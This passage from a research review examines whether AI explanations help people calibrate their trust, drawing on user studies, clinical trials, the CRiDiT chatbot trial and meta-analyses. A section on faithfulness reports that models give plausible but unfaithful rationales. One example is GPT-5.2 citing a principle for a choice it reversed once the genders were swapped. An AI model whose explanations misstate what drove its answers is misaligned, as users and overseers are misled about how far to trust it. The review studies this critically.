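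The favourite format, a plan followed by the solution, was second-worst both for false alarms and for locating mistakes. Plain step-by-step reasoning was best on both. People also rated it highest for how much they would rely on it and how easy it was to understand, so some of the ratings matched performance here.

The sample is too small to rank the formats with confidence. The favourite won by 13 votes to 11. Each person judged each format only once when looking for mistakes, so the plan probably led to 5 false alarms in 26 judgements and the plain steps to 2. The difference in how well people located mistakes is too large to be easily explained by chance, but each format had only six to nine solutions with inserted mistakes, and some mistakes may have been easier to see. The result is a good reason not to choose a format by popularity, but weak evidence that plain steps are generally better.

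Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who could not easily check the answers. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged an AI's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The shares of wrong answers accepted, given below, are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

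| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Raw reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People who saw arguments for and against an answer made no more correct judgements than people who saw the raw reasoning, so the figures from Palod and colleagues do not support their conclusion that two-sided arguments were the only design that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Raw reasoning made people accept more answers overall, while two-sided arguments left the total unchanged and shifted acceptance from wrong answers to right ones. The shift is promising for a design meant to calibrate trust. But both designs beat showing the answer alone by only about 7 points, with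 a standard error of roughly 5 if the judgements were independent.

The paper also states that raw reasoning and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its results, false trust was highest, at 47%, among people who saw only the answer. One-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers and more right ones, but the increase was larger for right ones.

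### Explanations that cite evidence

The verification argument suggests that an explanation should help when it points to something the reader can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In the part of the game that involved explanations, a team answered a question, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%.

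Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes, although they sometimes describe this difference as an effect of the explanations. The explanations were not randomly assigned and came from different systems answering different questions.

The AIs were more likely to be right when their explanations cited evidence, so players who recognised a right answer on sight would switch more often in those cases even if they ignored the explanation. An observer who watched recordings of the games judged that explanations were the deciding factor in only about 4% of the revised answers, or roughly 30 decisions, and that agreement between the two AIs was the deciding factor in more than half.

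Players also responded to features that are easy to imitate. The presence of quotation marks was the best single predictor of which explanation they chose, but only a weak sign that the answer was right. A designer who added a quotation to every explanation might increase switching to wrong answers as well as right ones. A better test would show players the same AI answers, randomly including or omitting the cited clue, and report the effect separately for right and wrong answers.

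### Why a test needs a group without AI

Studies that compare advice with and without an explanation can miss effects that the advice itself has on both groups. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model or, in one experiment, saw its answers automatically. The researchers chose questions that the model almost always got wrong.

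The table shows results for people who earned nothing extra for accuracy. The first row gives the range across the five experiments, and the confidence ratings come from one of them.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17–44% | 1–6% |
| Answered correctly | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Confidence in their answers (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

People who had the AI gave fewer correct answers than people who didn't, so some must have abandoned an answer they knew or could have guessed. Financial incentives helped only partly. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. When reminded of the payments before every question, people who could consult the AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. Judging by their answers, they lost an average of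 about 6 cents per question with the AI and half a cent without it.

Suppose a designer tests an explanation in a setting like this and finds that people decline to answer 2% of the time with or without it. The explanation would seem to have no effect on people's willingness to admit ignorance. The designer would need a third group, without any AI, to see that people using the AI had almost stopped admitting it. The experiment would also have to let people decline, since a forced choice between two answers hides the change.

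A comparison group without AI can also reveal problems with how people judge their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a study by Fernandes and others in which people solved law-school reasoning problems with a language model. They scored about 3 points above a baseline without AI but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

In the film experiments, the researchers deliberately chose questions on which the AI was wrong, so the results do not show that AI advice usually makes people less accurate. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was usually right, and its correct advice helped people more than its mistakes harmed them. It is also sensible for people to say "I don't know" less often when the advice is good. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying it to the same extent when the AI is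 usually right. They also did not test explanations, since they instructed the model to answer briefly.

### Does the explanation have to describe the model?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. Suppose the plant app writes "This is poison oak because it has three leaflets", but it gave that answer because the photograph shows a dusty trail. The explanation is unfaithful, even if the shrub does have three leaflets and the explanation helps hikers.

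Users can't easily detect when an explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In an earlier interview study by Kim and colleagues, many of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or sources. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and others in which people rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as responses with faithful ones when they saw each kind separately.

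Recent tests suggest that the explanations are informative but unreliable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as diagnosing heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The score is

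(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those another model wrote for the same answers, which suggests they contained some information about the model that an outsider could not infer. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

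Other researchers test written reasoning by deleting one step at a time and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that most of the 16 models tested usually gave the same answer without the deleted step, and calls such reasoning "decorative". OpenAI's o4-mini was an exception, with 74% to 88% of its steps necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. An unnecessary step isn't always false, since the model may be able to work out the missing information from the other steps. Still, a user who checks each step may be checking text that made no difference to the answer. Detail isn't a sign of faithfulness either. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and others that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, and longer explanations made people more confident in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

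Arguably, an explanation design can be validated without knowing whether its explanations are faithful to how the AI reached its answers. The designer claims that people will make better decisions about when to follow the AI, and a randomised experiment can test that directly. If the app writes "three leaflets", a hiker can look at the shrub and count them, even if the app really relied on the trail. Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee better decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can faithfully describe the reasoning behind a wrong answer. A person who shares the same misconception may find that reasoning convincing.

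The opposing argument is that people use explanations to decide how far to trust the system in other cases. A hiker who believes that the app counts leaflets will expect it to work on any clear photograph of a leaf. If the app actually depends on the trail, it may fail in a garden, and the hiker could not learn this from the explanation. An experiment that used only photographs of trails could show that the explanation improved decisions without revealing this problem. Faithfulness matters even more when the explanation is meant to show how the system works. A bank customer who is told that they were refused because of low income may spend a year earning more and then be refused again for the real reason.

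The evidence a designer needs depends on what the explanation is meant to make people believe. If it only makes statements about the case, such as the number of leaflets, those statements need to be true and checkable, and an experiment on people's decisions can be enough for the kinds of cases tested. If it describes what the system relied on, or is meant to help people predict where the system will fail, the designer also needs evidence of faithfulness. That evidence has to cover the text users see. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries of their models' reasoning, so testing the raw reasoning would not be enough.

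Even a high score on Mayne and colleagues' measure would not show that users make better decisions. Language models made the predictions, and people might draw different conclusions from the same text. Predicting an AI's answers also doesn't necessarily help people decide when to follow them, as Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment showed.

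## Studies of professionals and of systems in use

Most experiments on explanations recruit members of the public, whose decisions in the study affect nobody. Doctors and other professionals know their subject, so they may be able to check explanations that a novice cannot. They are also accountable for their mistakes, and they use the same tool every day, so an explanation's effect has time to grow or fade. Results from members of the public may therefore not apply to professionals.

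### Novices and clinicians on the same task

Researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia had non-experts and primary care providers diagnose skin diseases with and without several kinds of explained AI advice. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the non-experts became more accurate, but largely by deferring to the AI. They trusted a language model's explanations whether those were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The primary care providers resisted the AI's mistakes and did best when they saw only its prediction. According to Digital Health Insights, written explanations did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy, but did bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

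A company that tested its explanations only on the public would have seen accuracy rise and might have sold the product to clinics, where the explanations would have added little or nothing. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that timing also mattered, with people relying on the AI more if they saw the explanation before making their own assessment. That fits the research on cognitive forcing better than the student-support experiment by Spillner and colleagues, where answering first increased over-reliance.

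Medical training doesn't always protect people from a persuasive explanation. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners and found that written explanations caused over-reliance, which lessened when they also saw a map of the image regions that had influenced the AI. Perhaps the map gave them something to compare with the text. The format of the text can matter too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment by Spitzer and others in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning and were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model listed possible diagnoses.

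### Explanations of a biased model

The best-known experiment on whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which predates most of this work on language models. Its participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Regulators had recently called for explanations to limit the harm from AI errors, but nobody had shown that this worked.

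Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had systematically biased. About half the participants (226) also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that baseline, with 95% intervals.

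| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Participants who saw the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, a statistically insignificant difference, even though the explanations should have made the bias easy to spot. Some of them highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

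Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm from biased predictions. Their interval for the recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations could have made things slightly worse or undone nearly two-thirds of the damage. This rules out full protection but not a useful partial benefit. The study also tested only one style of explanation and showed each person only three biased predictions, too few to learn much about how the model tends to behave.

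### Four kinds of explanation for prescriptions

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, compared explanation designs on a task closer to daily work. According to Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, medical professionals used a mock-up of a familiar web tool to confirm or reject prescriptions. Clicking on a prescription showed the patient's profile and the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. The recommendation came alone or with one of four classes of explanation: local (about that recommendation), example-based, counterfactual or global (about how the AI works in general).

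Explanations could cause over-reliance, even though practitioners found two of the four explanation classes more understandable. An understandable design can therefore still fail to calibrate trust. Lu lists the study's measure of trust as self-reported, so the finding needs the same caution as other questionnaire results until counts of wrongly confirmed prescriptions support it.

Naiseh and colleagues also interviewed some of the practitioners, who wanted global information about the tool. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) connects this to interviews by Cai and others, in which pathologists asked how conservative or liberal an AI's decisions were and what data it had learned from. Much of this is disclosure about the tool rather than explanation of individual results. For example, a pathologist who knows that a tool tends to over-diagnose cancer can give less weight to its positive results without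 knowing how it reached them.

### Annotated brain scans

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) got a more favourable result in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They asked 125 participants from 10 countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Fifty participants were radiologists and 75 were novices, meaning other physicians and medical trainees, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which summarises the version of the study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Everyone read all 50 scans in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right about 80% of the cases.

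Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed. When the advice was right and annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who was right 80% of the time alone would then be right about 88% of the time. Because the comparison is with no AI, the figure combines the benefits of the advice and the annotations. It also covers only right advice, so it does not show whether the annotations led readers to follow more of the wrong advice.

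The paper's title also needs careful reading, because right advice was four times as common as wrong advice and so gave four times as many chances to under-rely. Given 40 pieces of right advice and 10 of wrong advice, a reader who rejected 15% of the right advice and followed 50% of the wrong advice would make 6 errors of under-reliance and 5 of over-reliance. Under-reliance would do more total harm, even though the reader handled wrong advice much worse.

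Still, other studies also find that professionals under-use AI. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals in which the more common problem was failing to use good advice, and average accuracy rose by only 2 points. (Its knee, spine and endoscopy tasks resemble those of Campagner and colleagues, so the two may share data.) In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, an error called correlation neglect. Volunteers behave similarly. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, they rejected two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them.

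In the three-session design, researchers can use each reader's answer without AI to estimate what that person would have decided about the same scan. This lets them separate mistakes the AI caused from the reader's own without using a two-step workflow. The estimate is somewhat noisy, because a reader may give different answers to the same scan on different days.

Several other medical experiments are weaker evidence about calibration because all the advice in them was correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, annotations improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66%, while the 3.41% improvement among radiologists was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice and acknowledges that wrong advice could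 impair performance.

Professionals are also hard to recruit in large numbers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw highlights. The gain from adding highlights was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real gain of one or two points. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a study of ten sonographers who estimated the age of pregnancies. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw a model's predictions. With ten people, one or two who respond unusually to an explanation can change the average.

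### Why working systems provide so little evidence

A benefit in a reading experiment may not appear in a hospital. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* found that an AI raised radiologists' accuracy from 87.7% to 93.85%. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of 9,954 head scans at a medical centre in 2021, in which AI did not significantly improve accuracy or speed up reports. The two studies used different systems and readers, so many things could explain the difference.

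One possible reason is the mix of cases. The reading experiment deliberately included many bleeds. If only 2% of scans had shown one, the radiologists' accuracy without AI would have been 81.65%, because they were better at recognising bleeds than at ruling them out. The same issue affects explanations. Suppose annotations add 10 points of accuracy on scans with a bleed and cost 1 point on scans without one. They would raise overall accuracy by 4.5 points in a test where half the scans show a bleed, and lower it by about 0.8 points where 2% do. (They might still be worth having, since missing a bleed is far worse than a false alarm.)

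Errors by a good AI are also rare, and over-reliance is visible only when the AI is wrong. Suppose a designer wants to detect a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that hikers follow. The usual formula gives about 390 wrong answers per group. If the plant app is wrong about 20% of shrubs, each group has to identify about 1,950 shrubs. If it is wrong about 2%, each group has to identify about 19,500. Someone also has to check what each shrub really was.

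Laboratory researchers get around this by planting errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study of radiologists in which investigators secretly shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category, which kept the errors plausible. Researchers could not responsibly plant errors in the care of patients awaiting treatment.

In ordinary use, people also learn the truth late or never, and whether they learn it can depend on what they did. A hiker who wrongly accepts "not poison oak" may walk past the shrub without touching it and never discover the mistake. A hiker who doubts the answer may ask a botanist. Suppose the app gives 100 wrong answers, of which hikers accept 60 and reject 40. If they later learn the truth about 10% of the answers they accepted and 90% of those they rejected, the records will contain 6 acceptances and 36 rejections. Over-reliance will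 appear to be 14% when it is 60%. An explanation that prompted more people to check would change these records even if it didn't change which answers they accepted.

People also choose when to consult the AI. Suppose hikers follow the app on 90% of easy shrubs and 60% of hard ones, and ask about equal numbers of each, so they follow 75% of its answers. They then learn from the overlay to recognise the easy shrubs themselves, so 80% of their questions are now about hard ones. They now follow 66% of the answers, though their rate for each kind of shrub hasn't changed. In a before-and-after comparison, reliance would fall and the explanation would seem to have made hikers more cautious.

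Such comparisons also make it hard to isolate the effect of an explanation, because companies rarely release one on its own. The same update may include a better model, a new layout and staff training. A company can solve this by giving everyone the update and turning on the explanation for a random half, but it has to plan this before the release.

Finally, professionals have reasons to follow or reject advice that have little to do with whether they trust it. Doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research described in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). A doctor who doubts a prediction may therefore follow it to reduce that legal risk. A volunteer in an online experiment doesn't face this risk, so the same explanation might change the volunteer's decision but not the doctor's.

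### CRiDiT: calibrating trust while a system runs

Some researchers want software to detect miscalibrated trust during use and correct it on the spot. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that attempts this. The name stands for Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust. The system keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1, one of how trustworthy the chatbot is (M) and one of how much the user trusts it (H), and calculates the gap:

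gap = H − M.

A gap above a threshold counted as over-trust, and a gap below the negative of that threshold counted as under-trust. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

M comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining conflicting evidence, which divides belief between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". M is the "trustworthy" share plus half of the "undecided" share. It starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. H combines whether the user accepted each answer with the user's ratings. Acceptance has about 85% of the weight, so the estimate called trust mostly measures reliance.

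In the over-trust state, the screen warns users to verify the output. In the under-trust state, it tells them that the system generally performs well and that they can rely on it. The chatbot can also receive an instruction to correct its answer, add an explanation or state its limits. In the trial, a hidden human operator chose these instructions, planted flaws in some answers, and judged how much each event should raise or lower M. Fifteen people took part, five for each kind of task, and produced 144 logged steps.

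One session, in which a non-expert did a legal task, shows how the system works and why its logs are hard to interpret.

| Step | What happened | M | H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session begins | 0.925 | 0.658 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Operator plants a flaw | 0.730 | 0.658 | −0.072 |
| 4 | User's trust rises | 0.730 | 0.876 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Operator plants another flaw | 0.492 | 0.876 | +0.384 |
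| 6 | User reacts | 0.492 | 0.650 | +0.158 |
| 8 | Chatbot corrects an answer | 0.730 | 0.695 | −0.035 |
| 9 | User notices an inconsistency; chatbot adds an explanation | 0.730 | 0.650 | −0.080 |
| 10 | User's trust recovers | 0.730 | 0.737 | +0.007 |

The large over-trust at step 5 is partly an artifact of timing, because the operator lowers M before the user has seen the flawed answer, and H can change only after the user has rated it. The cause of the recovery at step 10 is less clear. It followed an explanation, but it also came two steps after a correction, and the user may have needed time to accept the corrected answer.

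Across all the sessions, the results for over-trust appear to favour corrections:

| Response to over-trust | Times used | M rose | H rose | Gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Added explanation | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Statement of limits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ding and colleagues propose that the next version use corrections for over-trust and explanations for under-trust. But the difference between the two mostly follows from the scoring rules. A correction counts as positive evidence about the chatbot, so it raises M and tends to close the gap whatever the user thinks. By design, an explanation that leaves the answer unchanged adds nothing to M, so it could close the gap only by lowering H, and H usually rose. Correcting a bad answer is worthwhile, but it does not show that the user has become better at judging answers, and a real product would first have to detect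 the bad answers.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use their logs to separate the effect of an explanation from that of a correction. The software recorded each intervention at the same moment as the estimate it changed, and did not reliably record its type. Several events could occur in one step. The operator also chose when to step in, and 8 of the 21 interventions came within two steps of a fall in H, when trust might have recovered anyway. More sessions of the same kind would not solve these problems. The researchers plan to automate the operator's job, randomize the type and timing of interventions, and log each intervention separately from the response to it.

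The trial revealed other faults that a diagram of the system would not have shown. Every session began in under-trust because the benchmark score was higher than any user's initial trust. The thresholds would have triggered action on 103 of the 144 steps, but least often on the legal tasks, where they were meant to be most sensitive. Users also missed or ignored many planted flaws, with H unchanged after 16 of 25 drops in quality.

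The warnings seem to have had almost no effect on trust. H stayed the same on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps that had a warning and no other intervention, and on 19 of the 29 well-calibrated steps, where the design called for no warning. Trust changed no more often with a warning than without one, though the steps also differed in other ways.

### Change over weeks and months

None of the studies above randomly showed or hid an explanation in a working product and then tracked reliance for weeks, so they cannot test Google PAIR's forecast that warning users about possible errors will increase reliance in the longer term. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of empirical studies, found that relatively few measured how people's reliance changed after a system started to perform worse, or how well people's beliefs matched its performance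 over time. When reported trust fell, reliance did not consistently fall with it.

An effect measured in a single session could grow or shrink with use. After 200 shrubs, one hiker may have learned that the app is usually wrong when the overlay covers the background instead of the leaf, while another may have stopped looking at the overlay by the twentieth. A half-hour experiment would show little difference between them. Comparing experienced users with new ones does not establish how use changes trust either. Digital Health Insights mentions survey evidence that heavier users of AI trust its output more, but people who trust AI may use it more.

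Experience with an AI can also mislead its users. Digital Health Insights describes experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which an AI classified patients as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment and recommended more doses for the first group. The treatment worked moderately well in both groups. Doctors who saw the results still judged it highly effective for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive, and said they had mostly been right to follow the recommendations. Months of use might make such doctors more confident in the AI without making their trust better calibrated.

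## Meta-analyses and systematic reviews

A single experiment may have too few people to detect a modest effect, and its result may depend on an unusual task. A meta-analysis puts the results of many experiments on a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The usual scale here is the standardised mean difference,

*d* = (average score in one group − average score in the other) / standard deviation of individual scores.

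Researchers often report Hedges' *g*, a version of the standardized mean difference that corrects an upward bias in small samples. If hikers' scores on 100 shrubs have a standard deviation of 10 correct answers, an overlay with an effect of 0.5 raises the average score by five, and one with an effect of 0.1 raises it by one.

### What explanations add to advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the meta-analysis closest to a designer's question (XAI means explainable AI). It covers 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, and Haag compared the accuracy of separate groups.

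| People who saw advice with an explanation, compared with | Participants | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People who saw the AI's advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

People with advice and an explanation did much better than people with neither, but only slightly better than people with the advice alone. For the hikers, 0.09 is about one more correct answer in 100. The comparison with advice alone doesn't fully isolate the effect of explanations, because some of the advice-only groups also saw the AI's confidence.

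The small average has been stable. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, an earlier version with 16 studies, also estimated the gain over advice alone at 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The estimates for particular kinds of explanation have been much less stable:

| Gain over advice alone | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
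| Highlighted features and similar designs | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Similar examples | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactuals | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

Highlighted features had the lowest average of the three kinds of explanation in the first version and the highest in the second. The differences between the three were not statistically significant in either version, so the higher average for counterfactuals in 2024 was not a good reason to choose them over highlighted features. The intervals are also too wide to show that the three work equally well. Haag concludes that the type of explanation alone cannot account for the differences between studies.

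### Weaker studies, larger gains

Haag also graded each study with a standard checklist from medical research, which covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whom they excluded and how they chose the results to report. Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Common problems were missing details about random assignment and the exclusion of participants after they were assigned.

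| Risk of bias | Gain over advice alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

(The article's text calls the middle result significant, although the published interval includes zero.)

Excluding the four high-risk studies lowers the overall gain from 0.09 to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The drop is small, but the original estimate was only just distinguishable from zero, so the overall benefit is statistically significant only when those four studies are included.

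The low-risk grade is also more lenient than it sounds. Few researchers in this field publish an analysis plan in advance, so Haag counted a study as low-risk if the lack of a plan was its only problem. Researchers without a plan can try several outcomes, or several rules for excluding inattentive participants, and report whichever gives the clearest result. If an explanation had no effect and a team tested six unrelated scores at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26%. Real reliance scores overlap, which lowers that chance, but researchers have many to choose from. In Casolin and colleagues' bird experiment, which design did best depended on the score used.

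Selective publication is a separate problem. If journals prefer positive results, small studies will tend to be published only when their effects are large. Haag tested for this pattern and found no sign of it, which is mildly reassuring, but the test cannot detect selection that affects large and small studies alike. Haag also had to leave out eight articles because they lacked a necessary statistic and their authors did not reply to requests for it.

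### Do people and AI beat either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a broader meta-analysis of when people and AI do better together. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. There are more effect sizes than experiments because one experiment can test several designs and use several measures.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they fell short of complementary performance. Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give both less attention.

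The evidence does not fully support that recommendation for explanations. The analysis compares results with and without an explanation, often from experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems. Those differences could hide a modest benefit. Haag's comparison with AI advice alone is better suited to the question because each explanation group has a comparison group from the same study. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on the kind of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

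The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. Combinations beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI alone, and fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, which used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy for several tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the better of the two |
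|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |

The average of the two tasks is a gain of 2.5 points, which describes neither of them.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (by an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, people gained more from working with an AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

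That result measures the gain over people with no AI, so it mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice and does not prove that explanations work. Studies with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say that the results do not establish causes. They also did not correct for the number of factors they tested. In the comparison with people alone, smaller experiments reported larger effects, a possible sign of selective publication.

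### Counting positive and negative results

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly, so their review is more relevant to trust calibration than a meta-analysis of accuracy. They sorted the results by direction rather than pooling them, and counted seven positive, five negative and six with no explicit effect.

These 18 results cover everything the researchers varied, not only explanations, so they don't establish whether explanations help. The positive group includes cognitive forcing, second opinions and one "deductive" style of explanation. The negative group includes harder tasks and poor first impressions of the AI. The no-effect group includes similar examples, highlighted features and displays of the AI's uncertainty.

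A tally like this also treats "no significant effect" as "no effect". The studies averaged 309 participants. A study with two groups of about 155 can reliably detect an effect of roughly 0.32, but it would need about 1,940 people in each group to detect Haag's 0.09. If every explanation had an effect of 0.09, nearly nine in ten studies of average size would find nothing significant, and a tally would wrongly suggest that explanations don't help.

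The review is more informative about how researchers run these studies. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. In about 45% of the studies, the task did not match the participants' expertise. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so at least five could not have shown whether a design had just made people warier.

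### What an average leaves out

Pooling studies can reveal effects too small for one experiment to detect and show whether weaker studies report larger gains, but it cannot test a particular design. Haag's average of 0.09 comes from 68 comparisons that differed in task, AI and explanation. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.2, so most would lie between −0.3 and 0.5. For the hikers, that range runs from three fewer correct answers in 100 to five more. Haag found that five of the 68 results account for most of the spread, so typical designs may be closer to the average. But a designer cannot know in advance whether a new overlay is typical.

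The average also describes accuracy, which can rise even if people get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, two teams might test the same overlay and both find that it makes hikers follow 90% of the app's answers instead of 70%, whether or not the answers are right.

| | App right | Score without overlay | Score with overlay | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 90 of 100 | 66 | 82 | 16 |
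| Team 2 | 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The overlay shows a gain of 8 points in a simple average, although it did not help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. Haag acknowledges that accuracy does not capture trust calibration. The analysis also could not account for each AI's accuracy, because most studies either did not report it or used AIs that were too similar.

Meta-analyses can agree without independently confirming each other, because they may include the same experiments. Haag's meta-analysis and the 2024 one by Vaccaro and colleagues both include the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, so any flaw in those experiments affects both averages.

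### Two readings of a small average

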